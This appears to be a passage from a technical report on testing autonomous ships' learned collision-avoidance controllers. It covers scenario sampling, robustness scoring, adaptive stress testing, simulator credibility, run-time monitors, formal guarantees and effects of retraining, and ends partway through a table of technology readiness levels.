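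Taking test encounters from recorded traffic avoids relying on what a test writer can imagine. Müller and colleagues list studies that use AIS records to extract real encounters, generate artificial ones with the same statistics, or favour high-risk encounters in the selection. Encounters drawn at random from a strait's records roughly match what a vessel would meet there, and no hand-written set can be relied on to do that.

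Most recorded encounters are easy. Critical ones are rare in maritime data, so Müller and colleagues generated their own. If one recorded encounter in 1,000 is difficult, a tester who replays 10,000 of them gets about ten difficult ones. The records also omit boats that carry no transponder. Recorded ships don't react to the vessel being tested. A ferry that turned because of another ship will make the same turn in the replay, whatever the 50-metre vessel does. The tester can substitute a simulated ferry that responds, but then the realism depends on how well the model represents a ferry crew.

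A tester can also ignore frequency and spread the encounters evenly over the possibilities. Pairwise testing requires every pair of values to occur together in at least one encounter. Two factors with ten values each have 100 pairs, so the 50-metre vessel would need at least 100 encounters, and in practice somewhat more, instead of two billion. But these encounters can miss failures that need several conditions at once. Suppose the policy fails only when one ship has a particular bearing and heading and the other has a particular speed and range. One combination in 10,000 meets all four conditions, so a set of 200 encounters has about a 2 percent chance of including one.

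*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) names two other ways to spread tests. Latin hypercube sampling divides the range of each factor into as many slices as there are tests and uses every slice once, so 1,000 encounters cover 1,000 different bearings instead of ten. Sobol sequences also fill the ranges evenly, and the tester can add more encounters later without starting again. But neither method uses the results of earlier tests to choose later ones, so a near miss in encounter 40 has no effect on where encounter 41 is placed.

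### Turning seamanship into a number

To follow up a near miss, a computer needs a score that falls as the vessel's behaviour gets worse. Recording only collisions is not enough, because a ship that passes ten metres away gets the same result as one that passes ten miles away.

Temporal-logic formulas can supply a robustness score, which is positive if the vessel satisfied the formula and negative if it did not. The size of the score is the margin by which the vessel satisfied or violated the formula. For a requirement that must always hold, the score is the margin at the worst moment. For a requirement that must be met at some point within a time limit, it is the margin at the best moment in that period. When two requirements must both hold, the combined score is the lower of the two.

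Suppose the 50-metre vessel must always stay at least 0.5 nautical miles from another ship, and must turn at least 20 degrees to starboard within 75 seconds. The turn values come from Müller and colleagues, but the distance is invented. In one run, the vessel's closest approach is 0.62 miles and it turns 26 degrees in time, which gives margins of 0.12 miles and 6 degrees. To compare these margins, Müller and colleagues convert them to seconds, dividing distances by the vessel's top speed and angles by its fastest rate of turn. With their limits of 15 metres per second and 0.015 radians per second, the distance margin is 14.8 seconds and the turn margin is 7.0 seconds. The run's score is the smaller margin, 7.0. If the vessel had turned only 14 degrees, the run would have scored −7.0 and failed, however far away the other ship was.

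Conditional rules can inflate compliance rates, because a scenario counts as compliant when the rule never applies. For example, a vessel that meets no other ships satisfies the rule "if another ship crosses from starboard, give way." One policy that Müller and colleagues trained complied in 95.7 percent of 10,000 random scenarios, but a give-way rule had applied in only about a fifth of them, and in those the policy complied 78.3 percent of the time.

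Another approach is to score each run on several metrics and take a weighted average. Suppose there are twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1. The closest distance has a weight of 3, passing ahead of the other ship has a weight of 2, and the rest have a weight of 1, for a total of 15. In a crossing, the vessel gives way and passes astern, but only after switching between several courses and speeds. It scores 0.9 for distance, 0 on the four metrics for needless or indecisive changes, and 1 on everything else, so its average is 10.7/15, or 0.71. A single clear turn at the same distance would have scored 0.98. The average therefore reflects hesitation that would confuse the other crew, which a count of collisions misses. However, a dangerous pass can still get a high average if the other scores are good, unless a zero for distance or for passing ahead fails the whole run. The COLREGs also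 don't specify whether an average of 0.71 is good enough.

Vasanthan and colleagues discuss the tester's job but report no experiment. They assign most of the grading to software and have people set up the runs, spot-check the grades, investigate strange results, and add encounters from accident records and their own experience.

Human graders won't always agree. One captain may want a crossing ship to turn at four miles and another at two, and both can call their distance "ample time". Graders can also differ over when a stand-on vessel should stop waiting for the other ship to give way. Under the COLREGs, a stand-on vessel that acts early in a crossing should avoid turning to port for a ship on her port side, if circumstances allow, but the rules don't repeat this for when a collision is imminent. A policy that turns to port at that point may get full marks from one examiner and none from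 another. A test programme can measure this disagreement by having several mariners grade the same runs separately. Where they disagree, the developers need a clearer requirement before retraining.

### Searching for failures

Once encounters can be scored, a search can use each result to choose the next encounter. Sitorus and colleagues distinguish three aims. In falsification, the search looks for any encounter in which the system breaks a requirement. In most-likely failure analysis, it looks for the most probable of these encounters. Failure-probability estimation is used to estimate how often the system will fail, which a search built for either of the other aims does not do.

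Torben and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic*, combine falsification with a rule for when to stop. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that uses results at tested points to predict a smoothly varying quantity at untested ones. For every untested encounter *x*, it gives an expected robustness score μ(*x*) and a standard deviation σ(*x*), which is small close to earlier tests and grows with distance from them. The method works in a loop:

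1. Simulate some encounters and compute their robustness scores.
2. Fit the model to the scores.
3. Simulate an encounter for which the model predicts a low score or is very uncertain.
4. Add the result and fit the model again.

The loop ends when a run scores below zero, which means that the controller has broken the requirement, or when the tests cover the whole range of encounters to the desired confidence. A common way to write the second condition is

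μ(*x*) − *z*σ(*x*) > 0 for every *x*

where *z* is 1.64 for 95 percent confidence. If the model expects a score of 12 seconds with a standard deviation of 5, the left side is 3.8 and the tester can leave that encounter alone. With a standard deviation of 9 it is −2.8, and more runs are needed nearby.

Torben and colleagues tried the method on a collision-avoidance system for a small high-speed vessel, with requirements to keep a safe distance, complete the mission and obey the COLREGs. They report reaching a verdict in a feasible time and finding failures that would be difficult to detect by hand or by brute force.

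This stopping rule is the most explicit of any method here, but it depends on the model. The 95 percent applies to each encounter separately, so it does not give 95 percent confidence that no encounter fails. The model also assumes that similar encounters get similar scores. If a learned policy turns the wrong way in a range of bearings half a degree wide, with good scores on both sides, the model will predict a good score there and the method will never test it. The number of runs also grows quickly with the number of factors. Placing tests a tenth of each factor's range apart takes 100 runs for two factors and 100 million for the eight needed to describe two ships on steady courses. A Gaussian process can work with wider gaps where scores vary slowly, but testers have to show that the scores vary slowly there.

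Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failures of a system. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes its use on ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system then under development. Members of the validation team searched simulated encounters between two or three aircraft for the most likely near mid-air collisions and reported them to the developers. A variant of the method compared ACAS X with the older system it was to replace, which would suit a vessel owner choosing between a learned planner and an existing one.

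Sitorus and colleagues apply the technique to ships. In their tests, the learned component is the searcher, which steers two other ships towards the vessel under test. It can set up to five waypoints for each ship, with the angle limited to 30 degrees. The searcher loses reward when an encounter ends without a collision and when a ship's path bends abruptly. The vessel under test has a simplified collision-avoidance system that handles threats one at a time, a weakness the researchers knew about beforehand.

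Searchers trained with three different algorithms produced collisions in 68, 58 and 54 of the same 100 traffic cases. In one case the second-best searcher missed a collision that the other two found, and in another only the weakest found one. A tester using only the weakest searcher would have cleared 46 cases, including at least 14 in which the best searcher produced a collision. Even with identical settings, the second-best algorithm's total ranged from 58 to 71 over five training runs, each of which generally took more than five days on 64 processor cores.

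The 68 percent is not a failure rate, because ordinary ships don't steer to cause collisions. The researchers also didn't use real traffic to measure how likely the paths were. They assumed that small changes of direction are more likely than large ones, which is reasonable but doesn't establish how often two ships converge on a third in this way. Some of the collisions may also have been unavoidable. Müller and colleagues used only one other ship partly because two can easily create conflicting duties for a vessel. For example, a vessel must hold its course when one ship overtakes it, but it may also have to give way to another ship that is crossing. A tester has to check whether any manoeuvre would have prevented a collision before blaming the controller for it.

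The better a search is at finding faults, the more convincing it is when it finds none. Testers can measure this by planting known faults in copies of the controller, for instance by making one ignore the third-nearest ship, and counting how many the search exposes. If it exposes 20 out of 20, the formula for straight passes gives a detection rate of at least 86 percent, at 95 percent confidence, for faults like the planted ones. Faults that nobody thought to plant may be harder to find.

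Random draws allow another stopping rule. Under the standard Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next draw shows a new kind of failure is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of draws. If 10,000 random encounters reveal a dozen kinds of failure and three of them occur only once, the chance is about three in 10,000. The estimate doesn't work for a directed search, which may find the same weakness many times and miss a nearby one.

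### When the controller trains against the search

Developers want to fix the failures a search finds, and for a learned controller that means training on those encounters. In the experiment by Müller and colleagues, an optimiser steered the other ship to minimise the policy's robustness score. The other ship had to follow the traffic rules, so any violation was the policy's. In each round of training, the optimiser produced 16 new scenarios, with at most 320 attempts at each, and added them to a pool of up to 1,024 from which the policy trained. The researchers tried three optimisers and compared the results with a baseline policy trained on random encounters. They trained every policy for 20 million steps and repeated each training run ten times.

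They then tested all the policies on 10,000 random encounters and on 10,000 from the search. The figures are average percentages, given as a range where the three search-trained versions differ.

| | Baseline | Trained with the search |
|---|---|---|
| **Random encounters** | | |
| A give-way rule applied | 21.0 | 33.1–37.6 |
| Complied when a rule applied | 78.3 | 89.2–90.0 |
| Complied over all encounters | 95.7 | 96.3–96.6 |
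| Reached the goal | 75.1 | 44.3–46.7 |
| **Encounters from the search** | | |
| Complied when a rule applied | 35.9 | 71.7–73.3 |
| Complied over all encounters | 57.6 | 86.7–86.8 |

The improvement on encounters from the search is the largest in the table and the least trustworthy. Müller and colleagues drew those encounters from the pools used to train the search-trained policies. Unlike the baseline, those policies had therefore practised on the same kind of encounter, and perhaps on some of the same ones. The result shows that the training worked on encounters like those it used, but not how the policies would perform on encounters from a different search.

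The random encounters are a harder test of the claim, because the same process generated the baseline's training encounters. When a rule applied, the search-trained policies still complied more often than the baseline, by about 11 percentage points. But they got into more situations where a rule applied, so the violation rate over all encounters fell only from 4.3 percent to about 3.5 percent. They also reached their destination far less often, so an owner who needed the survey finished might hesitate to choose them despite their better compliance.

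A fairer acceptance test would use a search that played no part in training, preferably run by people who don't report to the developers. If the controller was trained against an optimiser, for example, the tester could use adaptive stress testing. The developers should see the failures, but once they have used those encounters for training, the tester needs new ones. Even in familiar encounters, the search-trained policies broke the rules in more than a quarter of the cases where a rule applied, and Müller and colleagues suggest adding a separate safeguard before deploying such a policy.

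### From failures found to a failure rate

Finding failures shows developers what to fix, but an owner who has to accept the residual risk also wants to know how often the remaining failures will occur. Each type of encounter therefore needs a weight, which is how often it occurs per hour. The failure rate per hour is the sum of these weights, each multiplied by the chance that the controller fails in that type of encounter.

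Take three invented types for the 50-metre vessel in its busy strait:

| Type of encounter | Times per 1,000 hours | Chance of failure | Failures per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ship on a steady course | 900 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.09 |
| Several ships converging | 90 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.09 |
| Ferry and fishing fleet in fog | 1 | 1 in 10 | 0.10 |

The total is 0.28 failures per 1,000 hours, or one in about 3,600 hours, far more frequent than the strait target of one in 100,000 hours. A test set with 1,000 encounters of each type would produce about 101 failures in 3,000 runs, or 3.4 percent. In service, only about 0.03 percent of encounters would end in failure. The raw test result therefore overstates the failure rate per encounter by a factor of more than 100, while a set made up mostly of single ships on steady courses could understate it.

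Weighting corrects this if the tester knows the frequencies. The fishing fleet in fog is the hardest encounter to count because small boats may not appear in AIS records. It also contributes more failures than either of the other types. If it occurs ten times per 1,000 hours instead of once, the total rises from 0.28 to 1.18. The tester also needs to know how likely the test method was to select each encounter. This probability is easy to calculate for random draws, but a search that keeps returning to places where it has already found problems doesn't provide one unless its designers build it in.

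Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, doubt that sampling can work at all. They wrote for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government. They argue that a complex autonomous system has so many combinations of inputs, memory contents, missions and possible actions that nobody could test even a representative sample. They add that its responses are too irregular for conventional experimental design to guarantee coverage, and that the right distribution to sample from is probably unknown "even in the absence of an adversary". They see efficient search for problem areas as a key part of the solution, though perhaps not enough on its own.

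In this argument, the number of combinations is a less serious objection than the unknown distribution of encounters. If 3,000 encounters drawn at random from real service produce no failure, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the chance of failure per encounter is below about one in 1,000, whether there are two billion possibilities or 118 trillion. On a commercial route, AIS records partly show how encounters are distributed, at least for large ships. But a naval vessel may face an opponent who learns which encounter defeats the controller and then arranges it. The frequency of that encounter in peacetime traffic would then be a poor guide to the risk, and the worst case that a search can find would be a better one.

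Torben and colleagues' method partly solves the problem of coverage. It can cover a stated range of encounters to a stated confidence when there are few factors and the scores vary smoothly. *Towards simulation-based verification of autonomous navigation systems* describes a prototype test system developed with experience from Norway's defence establishment. The system is meant first to find poor performance and ultimately to cover the scenario space sufficiently. A narrow operating envelope helps both approaches because it leaves fewer factors to vary. Sparrow and colleagues themselves see no new testing problem in functions with simple inputs, such as anti-lock brakes.

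They also argue that outward performance alone cannot establish that a system's decisions are dependable. Testers need to see inside the system to tell whether a bad turn came from faulty perception, poor reasoning or a poor choice between sound options. Sitorus and colleagues designed their method for models that suppliers keep closed. It can show that closed software fails, but a simulated collision does not reveal which part was at fault. If a learned planner logged the tracks it received and the score it gave each possible turn, testers could at least tell whether the system failed to detect a ship or misjudged it.

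Sparrow and colleagues would combine such evidence with the test results in a single argument for dependability. The US military already does this for explosives, using analysis to support accident probabilities of one in a million or lower, which no test could demonstrate. Sparrow and colleagues also warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly at the same time. If ten vessels in a fleet run the same frozen policy, an encounter that causes one to fail will probably cause the other nine to fail.

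## Learned controllers from simulation to open water

A simulator uses equations and rules to calculate how the vessel moves, what its sensors detect and what nearby ships do. Tests in the simulator can't show the effects of anything those equations and rules omit. Reinforcement learning makes this problem worse, because training favours whatever scores well in the simulator, including manoeuvres that work only there. A vessel can therefore pass thousands of simulated encounters and still fail at sea.

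### What simulators leave out

A common model reduces a vessel's motion to three parts: forward, sideways and turning. Its equation is

*M*ν̇ + *C*(ν)ν + *D*(ν)ν = τ

Here ν holds the three speeds and τ holds the forces and turning moment from the thrusters and the wind. *M* represents the vessel's mass, including the water that moves with the hull, *C* the extra forces that arise when the vessel turns under way, and *D* drag. Engineers estimate these terms through system identification, in which they run the vessel through set manoeuvres and fit the equation to the measurements.

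The equation has no roll, pitch or vertical motion. *ASVSim (AirSim for Surface Vehicles)* (Lesy, Herremans and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source simulator for ports and inland waterways that uses this model. It omits wave forces because the water there is sheltered. At sea, waves push a vessel off course and tilt its radar and cameras. ASVSim includes currents but assumes they stay roughly constant over short periods, whereas the tidal stream in a strait can change within a few ship lengths.

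Simulated sensors can perform better than real ones. ASVSim builds its radar picture from a simulated laser scanner and blurs each reflection into an ellipse that widens with range. This reproduces the geometry of a marine radar, including the shadows behind buildings, but not sea clutter (the echoes from waves). ASVSim also treats every surface as an ideal reflector, so a fibreglass fishing boat reflects as well as a steel tanker. The simulation therefore leaves out the weak echoes that make small boats dangerous.

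Delays are easy to overlook. Batista, Aravecchia and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surface Vehicle Control*, trained a controller for a small catamaran. The boat had far more trouble turning on the spot on the water than in simulation. The researchers suspected the hull model, the boat's inertia and the thrusters, but could not separate their effects using field data alone. Then they noticed from the sound of the propellers that the thrusters responded late. Using an oscilloscope, they found that a microcontroller on the boat limited how fast the thrust command could change, a limit missing from the simulation. Going from full reverse to full ahead took about two seconds.

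The researchers had also tried the controller in another simulator with its own physics engine, which was a sensible way to check whether the policy exploited the quirks of one engine. But both simulators used drag coefficients from the same identification tests, so comparing their results could not reveal errors in those coefficients.

Simulated traffic is often simpler still. In *Credibility-Aware Learning and Control for Safe USV Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2026), the other simulated ships follow straight lines at constant speed. This lets the researchers separate tracking errors from changes in the ships' motion, but the simulations cannot show how a crew alarmed by the unmanned vessel's late turn might make a bad turn in response.

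The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's settings during training so that the policy learns to cope with a range of them. Batista and colleagues varied one turning-drag coefficient by up to 100 percent and thruster force by up to 50 percent. Jiang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Platform Control for Autonomous Surface Vehicles via Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, also varied the delay before a command took effect, from 0 to 200 milliseconds. Even that range would not have covered the two-second reversal on the catamaran. Randomisation prepares a controller only for errors in the quantities that developers thought to vary, up to the size they expected.

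### When a simulator is credible

A simulator is credible for a stated purpose if its errors are too small to change the verdict of the test. Before making any comparison, the tester has to name the quantity that decides the verdict, the conditions and the tolerable error. ASVSim may be good enough to compare two ways of steering along a canal and still be useless for deciding whether a radar will detect a kayak in rough water. Lesy and colleagues consider it best suited to prototyping and training, and call for real-world validation before deployment.

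Lesy and colleagues checked one part of the ASVSim simulator, its images, against reality. They took a neural network that other researchers had trained only on real images and used it to label water, sky and obstacles in the simulated ones. Its labels overlapped with the correct ones by 99 percent for water and 94 percent for obstacles, so the simulated scenes were realistic enough for that network to recognize both. They leave open whether a network trained only on simulated images would work on real water, which matters more for deployment.

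For vessel motion, the most direct check is a set of paired runs:

1. Run a manoeuvre at sea and record the starting position, wind, current and tracks of nearby boats.
2. Set the simulator to the same conditions and run the same software.
3. Subtract the simulated result from the real one.
4. Repeat this across the operating envelope, using runs that played no part in fitting the model.

Suppose the tester of the hypothetical 50-metre vessel makes 20 paired runs and compares the closest approach to another boat. On average, the real pass is 0.04 nautical miles closer than the simulated one, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.05 miles. If the differences follow a normal distribution, standard tables give a factor of 2.4 for 20 runs. The tester can be 95 percent confident that at least 95 percent of real passes will be no more than 0.04 + 2.4 × 0.05, or 0.16 miles, closer than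 the simulation predicts. If the vessel must stay 0.5 miles away, a simulated pass counts only if it is at 0.66 miles or more, so a simulated pass at 0.62 miles does not count.

A pass-or-fail comparison needs more runs. If 59 runs that passed in simulation all pass at sea too, the formula for straight passes gives 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of similar simulated passes would also pass at sea. Both calculations apply only to conditions like those in the paired runs, so a week of trials in a calm bay gives no evidence about the simulator's accuracy in a winter gale.

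Test conditions can be difficult to record. Batista and colleagues first used local wind forecasts, which often did not match the wind at the test site. They then let the boat drift for eight minutes with its thrusters idle and measured how the weather moved it. The boat drifted at up to 0.34 metres per second, about a fifth of its top speed.

Testers cannot rehearse a near-collision with a real tanker, so they can instead run the real vessel at sea and feed simulated ships into its planner. This tests the vessel with its real hull, thrusters and delays, but it does not test the perception layer or how other crews react.

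### Steering without traffic, traffic without water

The experiments differ in what they put at risk.

| Work | Vessel | Water | Runs | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batista and colleagues | Real catamaran, 1.35 metres, 36 kg | Real, location not named | Number of field runs not given | Obstacles, traffic, perception |
| Jiang and colleagues | Two real craft, 22 kg and 5 kg | Real, location not named | Number of field runs not given | Traffic, perception, high speed |
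| Lesy and colleagues | Simulated passenger ferry | Simulated port channels | 250 | Real hull, waves, traffic rules |
| Zhang and colleagues | Simulated boat, 2 metres | Simulated square, 32 metres a side | 200 for each number of ships, from three to ten | Real hull, waves, ships that change course |

The controllers that had to avoid traffic were tested only in simulation. The heaviest craft used in the tests on real water weighed about one four-thousandth as much as Sea Hunter. The experiments are decent evidence that learned low-level control can transfer from simulation to small boats, but weak evidence that a learned planner would work on a ship.

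Batista and colleagues tasked their catamaran with driving over floating waste, while the software supplied the target's position. They compared the learned controller with model predictive control (MPC), a conventional method that repeatedly plans the next few seconds using equations of motion. In simulation, they set 399 targets for each combination of settings and shifted the boat's centre of mass by up to 12.5 centimetres. The learned controller reached nearly all the targets throughout, while MPC's success rate fell sharply.

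In tests on the water, the boat carried a 4-kilogram weight 38 centimetres to the right of the centre and towed an off-centre net of half-filled bottles. The learned controller took 14 percent longer per metre than without the load, and MPC took 15 percent longer. The learned controller's energy use rose by 27 percent, against 9 percent for MPC. Its average detour shrank from 25 to 16 centimetres, while MPC's grew from 70 to 78. The learned controller therefore kept a straighter path under a load it had no information about, but the large difference in robustness seen in simulation shrank to a small difference in travel time.

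The weight moved the boat's centre of mass by only about 4 centimetres, which is within the shifts of up to 10 centimetres covered in training. Without the number of runs, a reader also can't tell how much of the difference is due to chance.

Jiang and colleagues wanted one policy to steer different boats without retraining. During training, a "teacher" policy received nine numbers describing each simulated boat, such as its peak acceleration and drag. Because these numbers would not be available for an unfamiliar boat, a separate network then learned to estimate a summary of them from the boat's recent movements and commands. The resulting "student" policy followed a rectangle with rounded corners at 0.6 metres per second. The table gives average position errors in centimetres.

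| Controller | Simulation, five boats | Real 22-kg craft | Real 5-kg craft |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC tuned to each boat | 0.33 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Policy trained for one boat | 0.65 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| Adaptive policy for all boats | 0.84 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Policy for all boats, no adaptation | 1.49 | 5.6 | 9.5 |

The simulated and real runs are not paired, because the simulated boats had no delay, wind or current. Of the two learned policies, the one trained for a single boat had better figures in simulation but did worse than the adaptive policy on both real craft. A simulator's ranking of candidate policies therefore needs checking on the water.

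The adaptive policy also complicates testing. Although its weights are frozen, its next command depends on its recent history, so two runs that start from the same position can differ. In a separate simulated demonstration, Jiang and colleagues abruptly changed a boat's dynamics, and the estimate took about a second to settle. A tester would want to know how a larger vessel behaves during the equivalent period after losing a thruster.

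ASVSim's navigation agent had to steer the ferry through winding port channels, each with four buoys and two moving vessels. Lesy and colleagues trained it once, over 5,000 simulated trips, then tested it on 250 trips through 25 new channels. It reached the goal in 57.2 percent of the test trips and collided in the other 42.8 percent, or 107 trips. Its success rate in training was about 60 percent, so it performed about as poorly in unfamiliar channels as in familiar ones.

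Lesy and colleagues attribute most of the collisions to obstacles that appeared close to the ferry or directly ahead of it. The agent could use only the rear thruster and could not reverse, so some of these collisions may have been unavoidable. The experiment shows that researchers can train an agent in the simulator. Nobody proposes deploying this agent, and its collision rate does not indicate how often a system built for deployment would collide.

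Zhang and colleagues studied what happens when the perception layer underestimates its own errors. For three seconds in each scenario, measurements of other ships were delayed by two seconds and their error variance rose a hundredfold, but the tracking software's error model did not change. The researchers' training method estimates this mismatch and gives less weight to experience gathered while the tracks are unreliable. With three to six ships, the resulting policies reached the goal in 91.4 percent of scenarios on average, compared with 79.7 percent for policies trained the ordinary way.

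In a further test, the researchers added a safety layer that adjusts the policy's commands, and this raised success from 83.6 to 93.6 percent across scenarios with three to ten ships. With ten ships, more than the policy had met in training, it succeeded in 82.0 percent of scenarios, failing in 36 of 200. Success here means reaching the goal without a collision, so an owner who asked only about collisions would not learn how well the vessel followed the COLREGs. Only about 52 percent of its head-on and give-way crossing encounters met the researchers' criteria for those rules, which include a timely and substantial manoeuvre and passing on the correct side.

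### What a monitor saves, and what it adds

A run-time monitor that hands over to a simpler fallback can greatly reduce the reliability that must be demonstrated for the learned controller alone. Suppose the 50-metre vessel's controller makes a dangerous error at most once in 1,000 hours in the strait, and the monitor and fallback together prevent at least 99 percent of those errors from causing a failure. The vessel then fails at most once in 100,000 hours, which is the strait target.

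At 99 percent confidence for each claim, the tester needs about 4,600 hours without a dangerous error by the controller, plus 459 consecutive rescues by the monitor. Without the monitor, demonstrating the target would take about 460,000 hours. The tester can produce the rescues by deliberately making a copy of the controller give bad commands, as long as those commands resemble the real controller's errors.

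This calculation can be badly wrong if the controller and the monitor share sensors. If both use the same radar tracks, for example, neither will detect a fishing boat that the radar misses. Suppose one in ten of the controller's dangerous errors has this cause. The monitor then misses all of those and 1 percent of the rest, and the vessel fails about once in 9,200 hours, more than ten times the target rate. A monitor with its own camera or a second radar would help, though fog or spray could still blind several sensors at once.

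Detection tests have to count both missed dangers and false alarms, because each false alarm makes the vessel do something unexpected in traffic. Developers can reduce missed dangers by making the monitor more sensitive, but it will then hand control to the fallback more often. At some point the fallback is steering much of the time and needs as much evidence as the learned controller.

Switching time determines how early the monitor has to act. A cautious estimate of the distance at which it must take over is

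closing speed × (detection + switching + manoeuvre time) + required clearance + position error

If two vessels close at 25 knots, or 12.9 metres per second, and detection takes 10 seconds, switching takes 6 and the avoiding manoeuvre takes 60, they cover about 980 metres before the manoeuvre is complete. Adding a clearance of 0.5 nautical miles and a position error of 50 metres brings the distance needed to about 1,950 metres, or just over one nautical mile. An extra 20 seconds of delay would add about 260 metres. Testers should measure the slowest credible response, with the computer busy and the engine cold, because the average would understate the distance needed when the response is slow.

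The fallback needs testing in traffic, because stopping is less safe for a ship than for a car. A stopped ship may drift, and many hulls steer poorly without water flowing past the rudder. If the vessel is supposed to hold its course and speed in a crossing, the other crew may be planning to pass through the water where it has just stopped. In a 2025 US Navy test, one drone boat stalled and another ran into it. Holding course and speed is no safer as a general rule, because a give-way vessel that does so stays on a collision course.

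The right fallback depends on the encounter. Handing the choice to a remote supervisor helps only if the link works and the supervisor has time to understand the scene. The tester should start the fallback from the situations in which the monitor would take over, including when a sensor has just failed, because success from a calm start with ten minutes to spare does not show that the fallback would work in those situations.

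Conventional software can also be too slow or perform too poorly to use. Lesy and colleagues tried a standard planner that simulates up to 4,800 combinations of speed and turning rate and picks the best. After manual tuning, it took the ferry through one channel without a collision, but a typical planning step took 1.3 seconds, too slow to update the controls once a second. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, a controller based on MPC and the COLREGs collided in 61 percent of scenarios and averaged 298 milliseconds per step, about three times the 100-millisecond control interval. Researchers seldom tune rival methods as carefully as their own, so this isn't a fair measure of the method, but it is a good reason to test a conventional fallback rather than assume it works.

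Some safety layers adjust a command by the smallest amount that satisfies a limit, instead of replacing the controller. Sometimes no adjustment satisfies the limit. In one scenario with ten ships, Zhang and colleagues tested a rival layer that could find no acceptable correction from 2.7 seconds into the run, and the vessel collided 1.2 seconds later. Testers should log every moment at which a safety layer has no permitted action left, including in runs where the vessel avoids a collision.

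### What a proof covers

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many encounters, provided they all fit its model. In *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, Krasowski and Althoff (2024) express traffic rules in temporal logic and restrict the learned policy to actions that a separate calculation has verified as compliant. Because the guarantee comes from this calculation, nobody has to understand the policy's weights.

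For the 50-metre vessel, a guarantee of this kind would depend on several assumptions:

- The formulas capture what the COLREGs require, including the time limits that somebody had to choose.
- The encounter is of a type that the formulas describe, which for the version that Müller and colleagues adapted from this work means two power-driven vessels on the open sea.
- The vessel turns and slows as the motion model predicts, or within a stated margin of it.
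- The perception layer has detected every relevant ship, with position and speed errors no larger than the calculation allows for.
- The other ship moves within the limits that the calculation assumes.
- At least one permitted action exists at every step, or the vessel has an emergency manoeuvre for when none does.
- The code does what the mathematics says.

Zhang and colleagues give a theorem for their safety layer and list its assumptions, which lets readers see the limits of the guarantee. Under the theorem, the vessel will stay at least a set distance from one other ship, which the derivation assumes moves at constant velocity. The researchers measure that distance to the ship's estimated position and neglect errors in the vessel's own position. The theorem also assumes, without proof, that from every state the safety condition allows, the vessel has some action that will preserve the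 condition. An owner would very much want to know whether that is true.

Each ship adds its own constraint, and with several ships it may be impossible to satisfy them all. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the software relax the constraints at a penalty when necessary, which is practical but means the theorem no longer applies. The 82.0 percent success rate with ten ships is an experimental result, and the proof for one ship does not strengthen it. The theorem also does not cover the traffic rules, because the layer treats a turn to starboard as a preference and only distance as a constraint.

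With a proof, testers no longer need to sample every combination of bearing and speed inside the model and can instead check whether real conditions stay within its assumptions. Paired runs can test the motion model, and perception trials can measure how often a boat goes undetected. If the system misses a boat once in 5,000 hours, and a missed boat can cause a collision, the proof alone cannot support a claim of one collision in 100,000 hours.

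### What survives retraining

Retraining produces a different controller, even when nothing else changes. Zhang and colleagues trained each method five times with different random starting points. The standard deviation of the success rates was 4.2 percentage points for their own method and 11.6 for ordinary training. An assessor who approved one policy from ordinary training could later receive a much worse one trained the same way. Testing any one policy therefore provides very little evidence about the training method.

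Other evidence remains valid after a policy update. Engine endurance tests still apply if the update does not change the engine's workload. If the software that enforces the permitted actions has not changed, a proof about those actions still holds regardless of what the new policy selects, and tests of the monitor's switching time also remain valid. But the new policy may hand over to the fallback more often, or in situations where nobody has tested the fallback, so the tester has to measure the rate and type of handovers again.

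Evidence that the simulator is accurate can also become outdated when the vessel changes, even if the controller stays the same. When Batista and colleagues replaced their catamaran's broken propellers, they had to repeat the identification tests and update the model. Retraining the controller can have a similar effect, because the simulator's paired runs cover only the manoeuvres that the old policy made. A new policy that turns harder or runs faster may rely on parts of the model that nobody has checked. Batista and colleagues found that inaccuracies in the simulation often led to unexpected behaviour in the trained policy.

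When developers rerun a fixed set of encounters (a regression suite) after every change, the tester should compare the two versions encounter by encounter, because a lower failure total can hide new failures. For example, the old version might fail 40 of 10,000 encounters and the new one 30, but 25 of those 30 might be encounters the old version handled well. Supervisors would then meet failures they have never seen, and any restrictions written around the old version's weaknesses might not match the new version's.

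The suite can also restore a statistical claim if its encounters are drawn at random from realistic traffic and the developers have not trained on them. The strait vessel met about one ship or group of ships per hour. At that rate, 10,000 encounters without a failure would show with 95 percent confidence that the new version fails no more than about once in 3,400 hours. Meeting the strait target at 99 percent confidence would take about 456,000 encounters without a failure. A thousand processors, each running the simulator 100 times faster than real time, would finish that many ten-minute encounters in about 46 minutes.

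So computing power need not prevent a full retest after every update. But the result covers only failures in simulation, and running 456,000 encounters does not make the simulated radar or ferry crews more realistic. A retrained controller therefore needs new paired runs at sea, concentrated on the manoeuvres that have changed and the encounters with the smallest simulated margins. After a large change, it may have to return to an earlier milestone gate. Developers who want to update the policy every six weeks need to be able to finish those sea runs within six weeks.

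## What maturity means for a component, a behaviour and a whole vessel

If retraining can send a controller back to an earlier stage of testing, its developer and buyer need a shared scale for those stages. Defence and space programmes commonly use technology readiness levels (TRLs), which NASA devised for spacecraft. The levels run from 1, for a principle that researchers have observed, to 9, for a finished system that has worked in actual operation.

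### What moves a technology up a level

| Level | What the team has shown | Example: the learned planner of the hypothetical 50-metre vessel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A basic principle | Trial-and-error training can produce steering decisions |
| 2 | A possible use for it | A written proposal for a collision-avoidance planner |
| 3 | The critical function works in an early experiment | The policy avoids one ship in a simple simulation |
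| 4 | Components work in a laboratory | The policy avoids several ships in a detailed simulator |
| 5 | Components work in a relevant environment | The policy runs on the vessel's own computer with live radar tracks |
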